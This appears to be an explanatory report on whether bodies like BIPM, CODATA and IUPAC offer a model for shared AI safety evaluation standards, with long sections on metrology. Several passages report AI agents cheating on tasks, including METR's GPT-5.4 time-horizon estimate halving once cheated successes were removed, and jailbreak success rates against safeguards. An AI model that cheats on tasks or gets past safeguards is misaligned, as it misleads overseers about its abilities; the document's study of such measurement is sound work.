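# Can nongovernmental scientific bodies set shared standards for AI safety evaluation?

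## What is a shared measurement standard, and which of these bodies are really nongovernmental?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, tends to behave harmfully, or has safeguards that work. AI companies evaluate their own models, and government institutes and private groups also run evaluations. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, while doubts persisted about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

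Results from different AI safety evaluations are hard to compare. Suppose two organisations test the same model, and one finds that it helps with chemical weapons far more often than the other does. One may have tested a later version of the model, or they may have asked different questions, given the model different tools, or counted the answers differently. Without a common reference, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the model or the testing.

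Physicists and chemists have long dealt with this kind of problem. They keep common units, constants, atomic weights and element names in use around the world, mostly through arrangements that are not legally binding. Whether AI testers could do the same depends on what sort of standard they want and who would back it.

### What the tests are about

Some testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, this way. CAISI gave the model software vulnerabilities and measured how often the model could turn one into a complete working attack.

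Others look for a harmful tendency, meaning what a model does when nobody is pushing it towards harm. Gray Swan, a private testing company, publishes results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of cheating. The company gives AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0% in November 2026.

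The third common object of measurement is the strength of safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitors that should stop misuse. Testers attack them with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around them. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding on Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests of capabilities, safeguards and tendencies need different set-ups. A model can refuse a task it is able to do, so CAISI disabled system-level safeguards when it tested American closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private). Someone testing the safeguards has to leave them on. The set-up for testing tendencies is the least settled of the three. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises on testing capabilities and safeguards but sets tendencies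 aside, on the ground that researchers still need to learn how the set-up affects those results.

### Why two results for one model differ

Two testers can mean different things by "safe" without either making a mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on Gray Swan's chemical weapons test but poorly on this index.

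Tests with the same name can contain different questions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, from the organisation SecureBio. But the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 used an early variant with slightly different questions from the final one, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Google gave confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic included those scores but left out confidence intervals.

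Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which giving the model ten times as much text to work with raised performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* recounts that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then got about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

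Scoring may be the most awkward source of disagreement, because it can change the result even when the model and its runs stay the same. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

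When a second AI model does the grading, as is common, results also depend on the instructions it is given. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of these instructions. The share of answers from the model DeepSeek V3 graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the effect came from surface wording, since rephrasing alone moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the models tested, compared with 13.4 for all the changes together.

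Coverage has improved. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) called safety evaluations "largely not standardized". It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models. Gray Swan now has results for 54 models on one chemical weapons test, so those models can be compared with each other, but this doesn't show how Gray Swan's results relate to anyone else's. CAISI tried to make that connection in its assessment of Z.ai's model GLM 5.2 by comparing its own results with the developer's. However, Z.ai had reported no comparable results on agent security, where CAISI measured how often an attacker could hijack the model.

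### Four things people call a standard

The word "standards" in "AI needs standards" covers several things that work differently. A one-kilogram bag of flour involves four of them. The kilogram is a unit, an agreed quantity that anyone can compare a mass against. An inspector who checks the flour follows a test method, which specifies how many bags to take, what scale to use, and how to allow for the weight of the paper. A written requirement sets how far below a kilogram a bag may fall, and a legal rule makes it an offence to sell bags below that limit.

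A unit is set by definition, and it fails mainly when people don't share it. According to Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* (2025), pre-revolutionary France had by some estimates 250,000 different measures, which varied between towns and between trades. The metre began as a fraction of the Paris meridian and is now the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Reference values are a similar kind of standard. They are numbers that everyone agrees to use for some quantity, such as the atomic weight of carbon, but unlike definitions, they can be inaccurate, and new measurements can show this.

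Metrologists call any written specification of terms, methods or requirements a "documentary standard". A test method, unlike a unit, can be good or bad for its purpose. A requirement also involves a judgement about how much is acceptable, which measurement can't supply. The best-known publisher of documentary standards is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Under article 4.2 of its statutes, an approved standard is a recommendation that each member may follow or not. A legislature can make such a standard law without changing its wording, and ignoring it then carries a legal penalty.

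AI testing has pieces of the first three, though none of these pieces provides a unit for measuring danger. METR's time horizon is probably the nearest thing to a unit, since it puts different models on one scale that people can understand. METR also has something like a common method, consisting of a shared set of tasks, one way of scoring, and a small number of standard harnesses (the prompts, tools and control software around a model). When it expanded the tasks and changed its software, it announced the change and tested models again under the new set-up. The STREAM framework provides written requirements, listing details that a report on a chemical or biological test should contain.

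### Uncertainty, reproducibility and validity

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range that is believed, with a given level of confidence, to contain the true value. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kg might be good to within 1 kg. A measurement is reproducible if other people using other equipment get the same answer, after allowing for the uncertainty in each measurement. If a friend's scale is equally precise, a reading of 70.6 kg would agree with the first scale, but 75 kg would not. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A scale may measure weight accurately and still be a poor test of health.

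The kilogram shows how far the first two can go. The *Annual Review 2025* of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the world's measurement system, describes a comparison in which ten institutes realised the unit from its definition using three types of method. Their calibration uncertainties ranged from 12 to 57 micrograms, or 12 to 57 parts in a billion. The two institutes with the smallest uncertainties agreed, although their earlier results had not. BIPM also identified the largest remaining source of uncertainty in its own apparatus, an unwanted rotation of a coil.

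AI testers publish error bars. CAISI, for example, put 95% confidence intervals on its Kimi K3 results, which it called preliminary. But an interval computed by repeating one set-up doesn't show how the results would change under another. For DeepSeek V3, an interval based on one version of the grader's instructions would not have reflected the 24-point swing that came from changing them. Physicists have an advantage here partly because they know which possible errors to include.

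Better agreement between laboratories wouldn't show that a test is valid either. Ten laboratories might all find that a model refuses 98% of a list of questions about chemical weapons and still not know whether the model would help a patient attacker who asked different questions.

### Who stands behind each body

A "scientific body" can be a treaty organisation, a committee or a private association. The four that matter most here have quite different legal forms.

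| Body | What it looks after | Legal status | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM | The international system of units, and comparisons between national laboratories | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty, the Metre Convention of 1875 | 64 states |
| CODATA | Recommended values of the fundamental constants | Committee of the International Science Council, a nongovernmental association under French law | Mainly academies, research councils and scientific unions; government agencies and companies may join |
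| IUPAC | Atomic weights and the names of elements | Nongovernmental association under Swiss law | Normally one chemical organisation per country |
| ISO | Documentary standards | Nongovernmental association under Swiss law | One national standards body per country |

BIPM is the clear exception because it is intergovernmental. Seventeen states, including France, Germany, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Turkey, signed the Metre Convention, the treaty that created the bureau, in Paris on 20 May 1875. According to BIPM's *Note on the Legal Status* (2018), France recognises its legal personality and exempts its property from seizure, and the International Labour Organization also classed it as intergovernmental after examining its status.

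States also run the bureau. According to BIPM's *The benefits of acceding to the Metre Convention*, each member state sends a delegation with a vote to the General Conference on Weights and Measures, held every four years, and can nominate a candidate for the bureau's eighteen-member governing committee. The bureau is small, with a permanent staff of about 70. National metrology institutes, the laboratories that countries designate to keep their measurement standards, do much of the measuring. BIPM counts 259 institutes in the mutual recognition arrangement, which they use to show that their standards and certificates are equivalent.

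CODATA, the Committee on Data, was founded in 1966. Its parent, the International Science Council, describes itself in its *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025) as a "global, non-governmental and non-profit-making organization". However, the constitution of CODATA (2021) allows a government agency or a company to become an institutional member with one vote, the same as a national academy, although only the national members and the Council's scientific unions and other bodies may vote on changes to the constitution. A CODATA task group determines the values of the fundamental constants. It is not under BIPM's authority, but BIPM's *CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* describes a close relationship, because the units are now defined in terms of the constants.

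IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, perhaps best fits the term "nongovernmental". IUPAC's *Statutes and Bylaws* (2024) define it as a voluntary association of organisations that each represent a country's chemists. A member may be a chemical society or a national academy of science, and some academies are state institutions. Each delegation has one to six votes. The union can remove a member that doesn't pay its dues, but the statutes don't provide for removing one that declines to use IUPAC's atomic weights.

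ISO's legal form is a poor guide to who takes part in it. ISO describes itself in its statutes as nongovernmental, and its members are national standards bodies, only one from each country. But according to its membership brochure, many of these bodies are part of their country's government or have a government mandate, while others are private organisations. A civil servant can therefore cast a vote at ISO, though this doesn't affect whether the resulting standard is binding.

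The metrology system is evidence that shared standards can work without binding force, but not that they can work without governments. BIPM calls its system of units the "recommended" one, and laboratories follow it. But states founded the bureau by treaty, vote on its work and choose the laboratories that keep the national standards. CODATA and IUPAC are better evidence that a body can do this sort of work outside government, although some of their members may belong to the state.

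Some organisations that test AI, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, are arms of government, while others, such as METR, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, are not. Whether shared standards for AI safety evaluation could work without a legal duty to follow them is a separate question from whether they could work if no state founded, paid for or ran the body in charge. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

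## How do national laboratories come to accept each other's measurements?

In October 1999 the directors of national metrology institutes met in Paris and began signing an agreement to recognise each other's measurement standards and calibration certificates. A calibration certificate records how far an instrument's reading is from the correct value, and how uncertain that figure is. The agreement is called the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA), after BIPM's governing committee, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM).

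Suppose a Brazilian factory sells valves to a German company, which wants proof that the factory's pressure gauges are accurate. A local laboratory calibrates the gauges against its own equipment, and Brazil's national institute, INMETRO, calibrates that equipment against the national standards. The German buyer can follow the calibration certificates back to INMETRO, but if Germany has no reason to trust INMETRO, the buyer may insist on a second calibration in Germany.

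### An agreement without legal force

CIPM drew up the agreement under powers from the Metre Convention. But the preamble to CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) defines it as a technical arrangement among institute directors, and "not a diplomatic treaty". Under clause 10.1, each signatory accepts that the arrangement creates no binding rights, liabilities or obligations in national or international law. A director can withdraw with six months' notice. The arrangement covers only the institutes that sign and those they represent, so it doesn't oblige a regulator in the same country to accept anything. An institute can also recognise other countries' standards without recognising their certificates.

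Governments are still involved at almost every point. They designate the institutes, they or other official authorities have to approve a director's signature, and public money generally pays for the work. Some private companies also take part. BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* lists TransCanada Calibrations, for natural gas flow, and the Danish firm Hottinger Brüel & Kjær, for acoustics. But a company can't apply on its own, and these two are listed as their countries' designated institutes for those quantities.

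Of the participants on that list, 98 were national metrology institutes, 156 were other designated institutes and four were international organisations. By November 2026 there were 262 participants, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. The wider metrology system covered just over 100 nations, with nearly 98% of the world's GDP, according to CIPM (2022). Another 83 UN member states were outside it.

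### Why laboratories take part

Most ordinary calibration laboratories answer to an accreditation body, an organisation that vouches for their competence. Accreditation bodies and regulators need terms for accepting certificates from laboratories abroad, and those terms are only as good as the national standards to which the laboratories' calibrations trace back. The arrangement between national laboratories provides evidence about those standards. Governments can then base trade agreements on it, and those agreements can be binding even though the arrangement isn't.

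Small measurement errors can involve large sums of money. According to BIPM's *Evolving needs for metrology*, a 1% error in metering western Europe's natural gas would amount to about €800 million a year at 2000 consumption levels.

Institutes also have more reason to join as membership grows. Many countries can't afford to realise every unit from its definition, so their institutes send their standards elsewhere for calibration. If such an institute wants other members to recognise its own services, it has to get those calibrations from BIPM or from an institute whose relevant capabilities are already in the arrangement's database.

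None of this would have persuaded directors to accept certificates from laboratories they distrusted, but they distrusted few of them. Under clause 7.1, the arrangement's function is "to extend and consolidate pre-existing worldwide confidence in measurements". CIPM attributed that confidence to the international system of units and to the institutes' work in realising it. Laboratories had also been carrying out comparisons since about 1988, and for the first few years CIPM allowed provisional results based on them.

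The arrangement put numbers on trust that already existed between laboratories and extended it to more of them, which is easier than creating trust among strangers. AI testers who want to copy it have much less existing trust to build on, because their first joint comparisons are recent.

### How a key comparison works

In a key comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. Expert committees under CIPM, each responsible for a field such as mass or electricity, choose comparisons that test the main techniques in their field, because comparing every service that every institute offers would be impossible. The protocol for a comparison should state which other services a good result will support, which BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) calls "how far the light shines".

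One participant, the pilot institute, runs the exercise. It normally supplies the object to be measured and pays the organising costs, while each laboratory pays for its own measurements. The object might be a weight, a voltage source or a chemical sample, depending on the field. The pilot can send one object from laboratory to laboratory or a separate one to each. BIPM's instructions are detailed enough to cover the customs papers, which must never be inside the package. The circulation should take no more than 18 months.

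Worldwide comparisons are for the most competent and experienced laboratories. When a single object has to be sent to every participant, typically no more than three laboratories from each region take part.

The protocol covers how laboratories handle the object but doesn't have to cover how each one realises its own standard. This is deliberate, because the purpose is to find out whether standards realised in different ways agree. If every laboratory followed the same procedure, they could all make the same mistake and still agree.

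Each laboratory reports its value to the pilot within six weeks of finishing. It must also supply an uncertainty budget, an itemised list of possible sources of measurement error with an estimate for each. The pilot omits any value without an uncertainty budget from the draft report.

If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy, so the laboratory can't adjust its answer towards everyone else's. If the laboratory finds no numerical error, the result stands.

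The pilot then writes a report, called Draft A, which names every laboratory and goes only to the participants. Once they all agree on it, it becomes Draft B and goes to the expert committee. After the committee approves it, BIPM publishes the results in an open database. At any of these stages, a laboratory can withdraw a result it dislikes only if something outside the laboratory caused it, such as the travelling object drifting or breaking. Since the end of 2025, the full reports have appeared on the *CIPM MRA Comparison reports* page of BIPM's website. They previously appeared in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*.

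### Calculating a degree of equivalence

The pilot combines the results into a reference value and judges each laboratory against it. This is often a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, weighted each value by one over the square of its standard uncertainty. (A standard uncertainty is one standard deviation, and doubling it gives an "expanded" uncertainty, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%.) If laboratory $i$ reports the value $x_i$ with standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$, the reference value is

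$$x_{\text{ref}} = \frac{x_1/u^2(x_1) + \dots + x_N/u^2(x_N)}{1/u^2(x_1) + \dots + 1/u^2(x_N)}$$

and its own standard uncertainty comes from

$$\frac{1}{u^2(x_{\text{ref}})} = \frac{1}{u^2(x_1)} + \dots + \frac{1}{u^2(x_N)}$$

A laboratory's degree of equivalence consists of two numbers, its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

$$d_i = x_i - x_{\text{ref}}, \qquad U(d_i) = 2u(d_i), \qquad u^2(d_i) = u^2(x_i) - u^2(x_{\text{ref}})$$

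The last formula has a minus sign because the laboratory's own value is part of the mean. If that value is too high, it pulls the mean up, so the gap between the two varies less than it otherwise would. For a laboratory that didn't contribute to the mean, the sign would be plus, because subtracting one uncertain number from another normally adds their variances.

In an invented example, three laboratories, A, B and C, measure the length of the same steel rod. C's standard uncertainty is twice that of A or B, so its value gets a quarter of the weight given to each of theirs. The reference value, which is the weighted mean, is about 10.0016 mm, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.0007 mm.

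| Laboratory | Reported value | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from reference | Expanded uncertainty of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.002 | 0.001 | +0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| B | 10.000 | 0.001 | −0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| C | 10.006 | 0.002 | +0.0044 | 0.0038 |

Laboratory C differs from the reference value by 0.0044, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of 0.0038, so it disagrees with the reference value at the 95% level. B's difference also slightly exceeds its uncertainty. C gained no advantage from helping to set the reference value. If the pilot left C out, the reference value would be 10.001, and C would differ from it by 0.0050, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.0042. Before rounding, the ratio of difference to uncertainty is exactly the same in both cases.

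There is a further problem with this example, which is that the three results don't fit together well enough to justify a weighted mean at all. Bich and colleagues check for this by dividing each squared deviation by the square of the laboratory's standard uncertainty and adding up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(x_1 - x_{\text{ref}})^2}{u^2(x_1)} + \dots + \frac{(x_N - x_{\text{ref}})^2}{u^2(x_N)}$$

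If three laboratories have all judged their uncertainties well, this total should average about 2. Here it is 7.6. A total that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and Bich and colleagues count anything below 5% as a failure.

The next step is partly a matter of choice. Bich and colleagues would first look for a mistake and, if that didn't settle the matter, use the median, which one stray result can't shift much. In the example, the median gives a reference value of about 10.002 and wider uncertainties, so all three laboratories are compatible with the reference value, though C only barely.

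In *The evaluation of key comparison data*, Cox (2007) instead looked for the largest set of results that are consistent with each other. A and B agree best, so the reference value would be 10.001 and only C would be outside the set. When measurements of the fundamental constants disagree in a similar way, CODATA often enlarges the stated uncertainties.

So the same three reports can leave two, one or no laboratories outside, depending on the method. This is a good reason to choose the method before anyone has seen the results, and the protocol of a worldwide comparison has to describe a method. Metrologists are still working on the statistics. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explained a task group's proposed improvements to the rules.

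CIPM considers the reference value a close approximation of the true value in most cases, but accepts that an individual laboratory's value may be closer. If A and B had made the same error, C might be right. For some comparisons, the expert committee decides that no reference value is appropriate, and the report gives only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

### Linking the regions

Three institutes from each region make up a small share of the 262. The rest take part in comparisons run by six regional metrology organisations, including EURAMET in Europe and AFRIMETS in Africa. Some laboratories take part in both the regional and the worldwide comparison, and their results link the two, because a regional comparison doesn't produce its own reference value.

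Suppose laboratory A, which was 0.0004 mm high in the worldwide comparison, measures a different rod in a regional one and gets 20.0010 mm. If A is still high by the same amount, the reference value for the new rod is 20.0006 mm, and the pilot can judge the region's other laboratories against that. But A may have changed in the meantime, and its measurements are themselves uncertain, so the link adds some uncertainty to everyone's result. BIPM recommends at least two linking laboratories.

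A degree of equivalence from a regional comparison has the same status as one from a worldwide comparison. An institute in a small country can therefore show that its standards agree with those of an institute on another continent, even if the two have never measured the same object.

### From comparisons to certificates

Comparing national standards only partly shows a customer whether a particular calibration certificate is reliable. Each institute therefore declares a list of its "calibration and measurement capabilities". Each entry gives a quantity, a range and the uncertainty that ordinary customers can expect. For example, an institute might declare that it can calibrate steel rods between 5 and 100 mm with an expanded uncertainty of 0.004 mm.

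Before an institute can declare anything, it needs an approved quality management system, meaning its procedures for training staff, maintaining equipment, handling complaints and correcting mistakes. The system has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, a documentary standard for testing and calibration laboratories. BIPM's *Quality management systems in the CIPM MRA* (2021) makes the regional organisation responsible for reviewing each system, with or without help from an accreditation body. The institute then reports every year on anything that might affect its services, such as key staff leaving, and has a full review at least every five years.

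The capabilities go through two rounds of peer review. Experts in the institute's own region check them first, and then the other regions have three weeks to say whether they want to review them. A region that doesn't answer eventually loses its right to review them. If a reviewing region asks for changes, the institute revises the entry and the reviewing regions vote. A single negative vote blocks approval, according to BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024). Reviewers who can't judge from the paperwork can ask to visit the laboratory.

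In November 2026 the database held 26,448 capabilities, 1,290 key comparisons and 786 supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons don't. With about thirteen capabilities for each comparison, the system depends heavily on experts judging how far a comparison's result extends. BIPM calls comparisons the ideal evidence, but reviewers can also accept publications, reports from site visits and participation in regional projects.

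### When a laboratory does badly

A laboratory with a poor result first suffers some embarrassment, since the published report gives its name and deviation, but it isn't fined. If the deviation is significant and nobody can resolve it, a note goes next to the laboratory's declared capabilities. The laboratory can then withdraw the services concerned or declare a larger uncertainty for them. In the example, laboratory C might raise its declared expanded uncertainty from 0.004 mm to 0.005 mm. It could keep calibrating rods, but customers who needed the smaller uncertainty would have to go elsewhere.

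When a result conflicts with a laboratory's capability in the database, the laboratory's regional organisation has 90 days to produce a plan to fix the problem. If the plan hasn't worked within six months of the discovery, the regional organisation must ask for the entry to be suspended ("greyed out") until the laboratory can show that the problem is solved.

A laboratory that believes its result was unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant. The old result stays in the original report, and the new exercise counts as a separate comparison. The technical committees handle disagreements about results or their interpretation, and CIPM decides any they can't settle.

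All these penalties work through the database, and they matter because accreditation bodies, regulators and customers use it. They would have little effect on a laboratory whose customers never checked it.

### What it costs

National institutes pay most of the cost. BIPM put its own cost at about €9 million in 2002, and a member state's contribution was usually less than 1% of what it spent on its national institute. Those institutes would exist without the arrangement, but comparisons and reviews take up a good deal of their scientists' time.

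BIPM commissioned the consultancy KPMG to estimate the arrangement's benefits. From a survey of the institutes, KPMG estimated that each one saved about €75,000 for every other institute with which it had mutual recognition, or around €85 million a year in all. These figures are old and probably overstate the savings. They assume that the institutes would otherwise have achieved the same recognition through separate deals between pairs, which BIPM itself described as hopelessly expensive. Most of those deals would never have happened, so most of the €85 million isn't money that anyone would have spent. The arrangement's more convincing benefit is recognition on a scale that separate deals couldn't reach.

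After 15 years, the directors of several institutes asked for a review. By then, maintaining almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities had become a burden. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) called the arrangement a great success but concluded that the total effort should not rise further.

The group wanted the committees to plan comparisons over the long term, limit the number of participants and apply each result as widely as they reasonably could. It suggested matching the amount of review to the risk of a wrong entry. It also tried to stop institutes from measuring success by the number of their capabilities, and advised them to look at the share of their services that the entries covered.

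The number of capabilities has grown by only about 10% in the ten years since, so the advice may have had some effect. Reviewers still have plenty to do, though. In chemistry and biology alone, the regional organisations submitted 311 new or revised entries for the 2026 review, according to BIPM. Some institutes had replaced several narrow entries with a few broad ones, but many others were still submitting more each year. BIPM also put two years of "difficulties and delays" in thermometry reviews on the agenda for a 2026 meeting. The central committees can encourage institutes to declare fewer capabilities, but each institute decides how many to submit.

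## How does CODATA choose a number when experiments disagree?

CODATA publishes recommended values for the fundamental constants, such as the mass of the electron and the gravitational constant. As far as anyone knows, these quantities are the same everywhere, so every good experiment should give the same number. But experiments often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, and CODATA still has to recommend one value.

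### A committee with official standing

Physicists were compiling lists of recommended values for the constants well before CODATA existed, and Raymond Birge published one in 1929. In 1969 researchers at RCA Laboratories and the University of Pennsylvania published a complete set, which grew out of their own measurement of one constant. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that other scientists received the set well, but that it had no formal link to an internationally recognised scientific body. CODATA set up its Task Group on Fundamental Constants, also in 1969, to produce an internationally accepted set periodically.

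The main difference between the two efforts was that the Task Group was a standing committee, which could promise to update its values and gave scientists in different countries a reason to use the same list. Expertise was a smaller difference, since Barry Taylor, first author on the 1969 paper, later joined the Task Group and co-wrote its latest report with three others.

The Task Group belongs to a nongovernmental body, but staff at state laboratories do much of its work. Of the 16 members named in the latest report, nine are from national metrology institutes, including those of the United States, China and Germany, and two are from BIPM. All four authors are from the US institute, NIST, which also hosts the values on its website. The chair, Krzysztof Pachucki, is at the University of Warsaw.

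### Fitting all the constants together

The values of the constants rarely come from direct measurement, as Physics Today's *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants* explains. Nobody can put an electron on a scale. Physicists instead measure quantities that depend on several constants at once, and they use theory to work out how the constants are related. For example, they can measure how an atom of rubidium recoils when it absorbs or emits light, which gives the Planck constant $h$ divided by the atom's mass. That ratio should satisfy

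$$\frac{h}{m(\text{Rb})} \doteq \frac{A_r(\text{e})}{A_r(\text{Rb})} \cdot \frac{c\,\alpha^2}{2R_\infty}$$

The right-hand side contains the relative masses of the electron and the rubidium atom, the speed of light $c$, the fine-structure constant $\alpha$ (which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force) and the Rydberg constant $R_\infty$ (which comes from the light that hydrogen absorbs and emits). The dot over the equals sign means the two sides should agree only to within the errors. The Task Group calls this an observational equation and writes one for each piece of data.

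A least-squares adjustment finds the set of constants that fits all these equations best. Suppose someone weighs two parcels and gets 10.0 kg and 20.0 kg, then weighs them together and gets 30.3 kg. Each reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 kg. No pair of weights fits all three readings. The best compromise is 10.1 kg and 20.1 kg, which leaves each reading 0.1 kg out. Chi-squared, the measure of misfit from the key comparisons, comes to 3:

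$$\chi^2 = \left(\frac{10.0-10.1}{0.1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{20.0-20.1}{0.1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{30.3-30.2}{0.1}\right)^2 = 3$$

There are three readings and two unknown weights, so there is one "degree of freedom", meaning one reading more than the minimum needed. If the stated uncertainties are right, chi-squared should on average equal the number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$. The Birge ratio compares the two:

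$$R_B = \sqrt{\chi^2/\nu}$$

Here the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the readings disagree more than they should, but with so few readings, a ratio this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

With only the first two readings, the fit would have been perfect and nobody would have suspected the scale. Mohr and colleagues warn that CODATA is too often in this position, with only one measurement of an important quantity.

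The method also depends on equations that everyone trusts. AI testers have no equation relating a model's jailbreak rate to its score on a hacking test, and it isn't clear that two testers' scores estimate the same quantity.

### What happened in 2022

The 2022 adjustment used 133 inputs to find 79 constants, leaving 54 degrees of freedom. At the first attempt, chi-squared was 109.6 and the Birge ratio was 1.42. Disagreement that large had a 0.001% probability of arising by chance. Eight of the 133 inputs produced about 70% of the disagreement.

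CODATA has long required that no input be more than two standard uncertainties from its fitted value. When some inputs exceed that limit, the group multiplies the uncertainties of a related set of data by an expansion factor large enough to bring them within it. The data for the fine-structure constant, $\alpha$, needed a factor of 2.5. The group's value for $\alpha$ depends mainly on three experiments, whose results for $1/\alpha$ all begin 137.035999. The table gives the next three digits, with uncertainties in the same units. The weighted mean of the three is 178.

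| Experiment | Next three digits | Stated uncertainty | Distance from mean, in stated uncertainties | Distance after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, recoil of caesium atoms | 046 | 27 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Paris, recoil of rubidium atoms | 206 | 11 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Northwestern, magnetism of the electron | 166 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Multiplying every uncertainty by the same number doesn't change the relative weights, so the mean stays the same, but its uncertainty rises from about 8 to 21.

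The group applied a factor of 1.7 to about 60 inputs on the energy levels of hydrogen and related atoms. Six measured frequencies made this necessary, and four of them had almost no influence on the results. The group did not apply the factor to the six alone because that would have changed the relative weights of the inputs. Weak measurements can therefore make the recommended values look less certain than they would if based only on the better measurements. Mohr and colleagues call this situation "problematic" and ask for new measurements of the frequencies concerned.

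With both factors in place, chi-squared fell to 44.2, for which the corresponding probability is 83%, and the Birge ratio fell to 0.90.

### Judgements the calculation can't make

The Task Group leaves out some data for routine reasons. When a laboratory improves its experiment, the new result usually replaces the old one. In some past adjustments, the group also dropped measurements that contributed less than 1% to the value of the quantity they measured.

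The gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, has been the least well known of the major constants for decades. The largest of the 16 measurements CODATA considers exceeds the smallest by more than 500 parts per million, according to *WG13 report 2024* (2024), from a working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP). Before CODATA expanded the uncertainties, the worst outlier was a 2014 result from BIPM, which was 7.75 standard uncertainties from the fitted value.

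The group multiplied all 16 uncertainties by 3.9, just enough to bring that outlier within the limit of two. The recommended value is $6.67430 \times 10^{-11}$ in SI units, with a standard uncertainty of 22 parts per million. Without the factor, the uncertainty would have been about 6 parts per million.

The factor of 3.9 follows by arithmetic from the group's limit of two. But the group had to judge whether to expand every uncertainty or throw out BIPM's result, and whether to keep the six measurements that contributed less than 1%. It kept the six because the disagreements were so large that it wanted the value to reflect all the data.

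A team at NIST has since spent ten years repeating BIPM's experiment with BIPM's own balance. Its leader, Stephan Schlamminger, worried about unconsciously steering the answer towards BIPM's result, so he asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from some of the measured masses. He opened the envelope containing the number during a conference talk in July 2024. In April 2026 the team published a value of $6.67387 \times 10^{-11}$, more than 0.02% below BIPM's. IUPAP (2025) put the new value below CODATA's and BIPM's earlier values above it, so essentially the same apparatus has now given answers on both sides of the recommended value, and nobody knows why.

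The radius of the proton posed a different problem. Physicists can estimate it by scattering electrons off protons or by studying the energy levels of hydrogen. They can also study the energy levels of "muonic" hydrogen, in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, replaces the electron. The group used scattering results in 2018 but left them out in 2022, because physicists didn't agree on how to analyse them and different methods gave significantly different radii.

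The minutes of the group's September 2022 meeting (Bielsa and Pachucki, 2022) list a proposal to include all the new results from one method of analysis, but the group left them out. This probably had little effect on the number, because their uncertainties were more than ten times those of the muonic results.

Measurements of the proton's radius still disagreed without the scattering data. Those using ordinary hydrogen and deuterium give about 0.853 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre), while the muonic measurements give about 0.841. The gap is 2.8 times the combined uncertainty. CODATA's *TGFC*, a web page on the group's past work, says the muonic data, first included in the 2018 adjustment, resolved a discrepancy that dated from 2010. But Mohr and colleagues concluded after the next adjustment that the puzzle "is not yet over".

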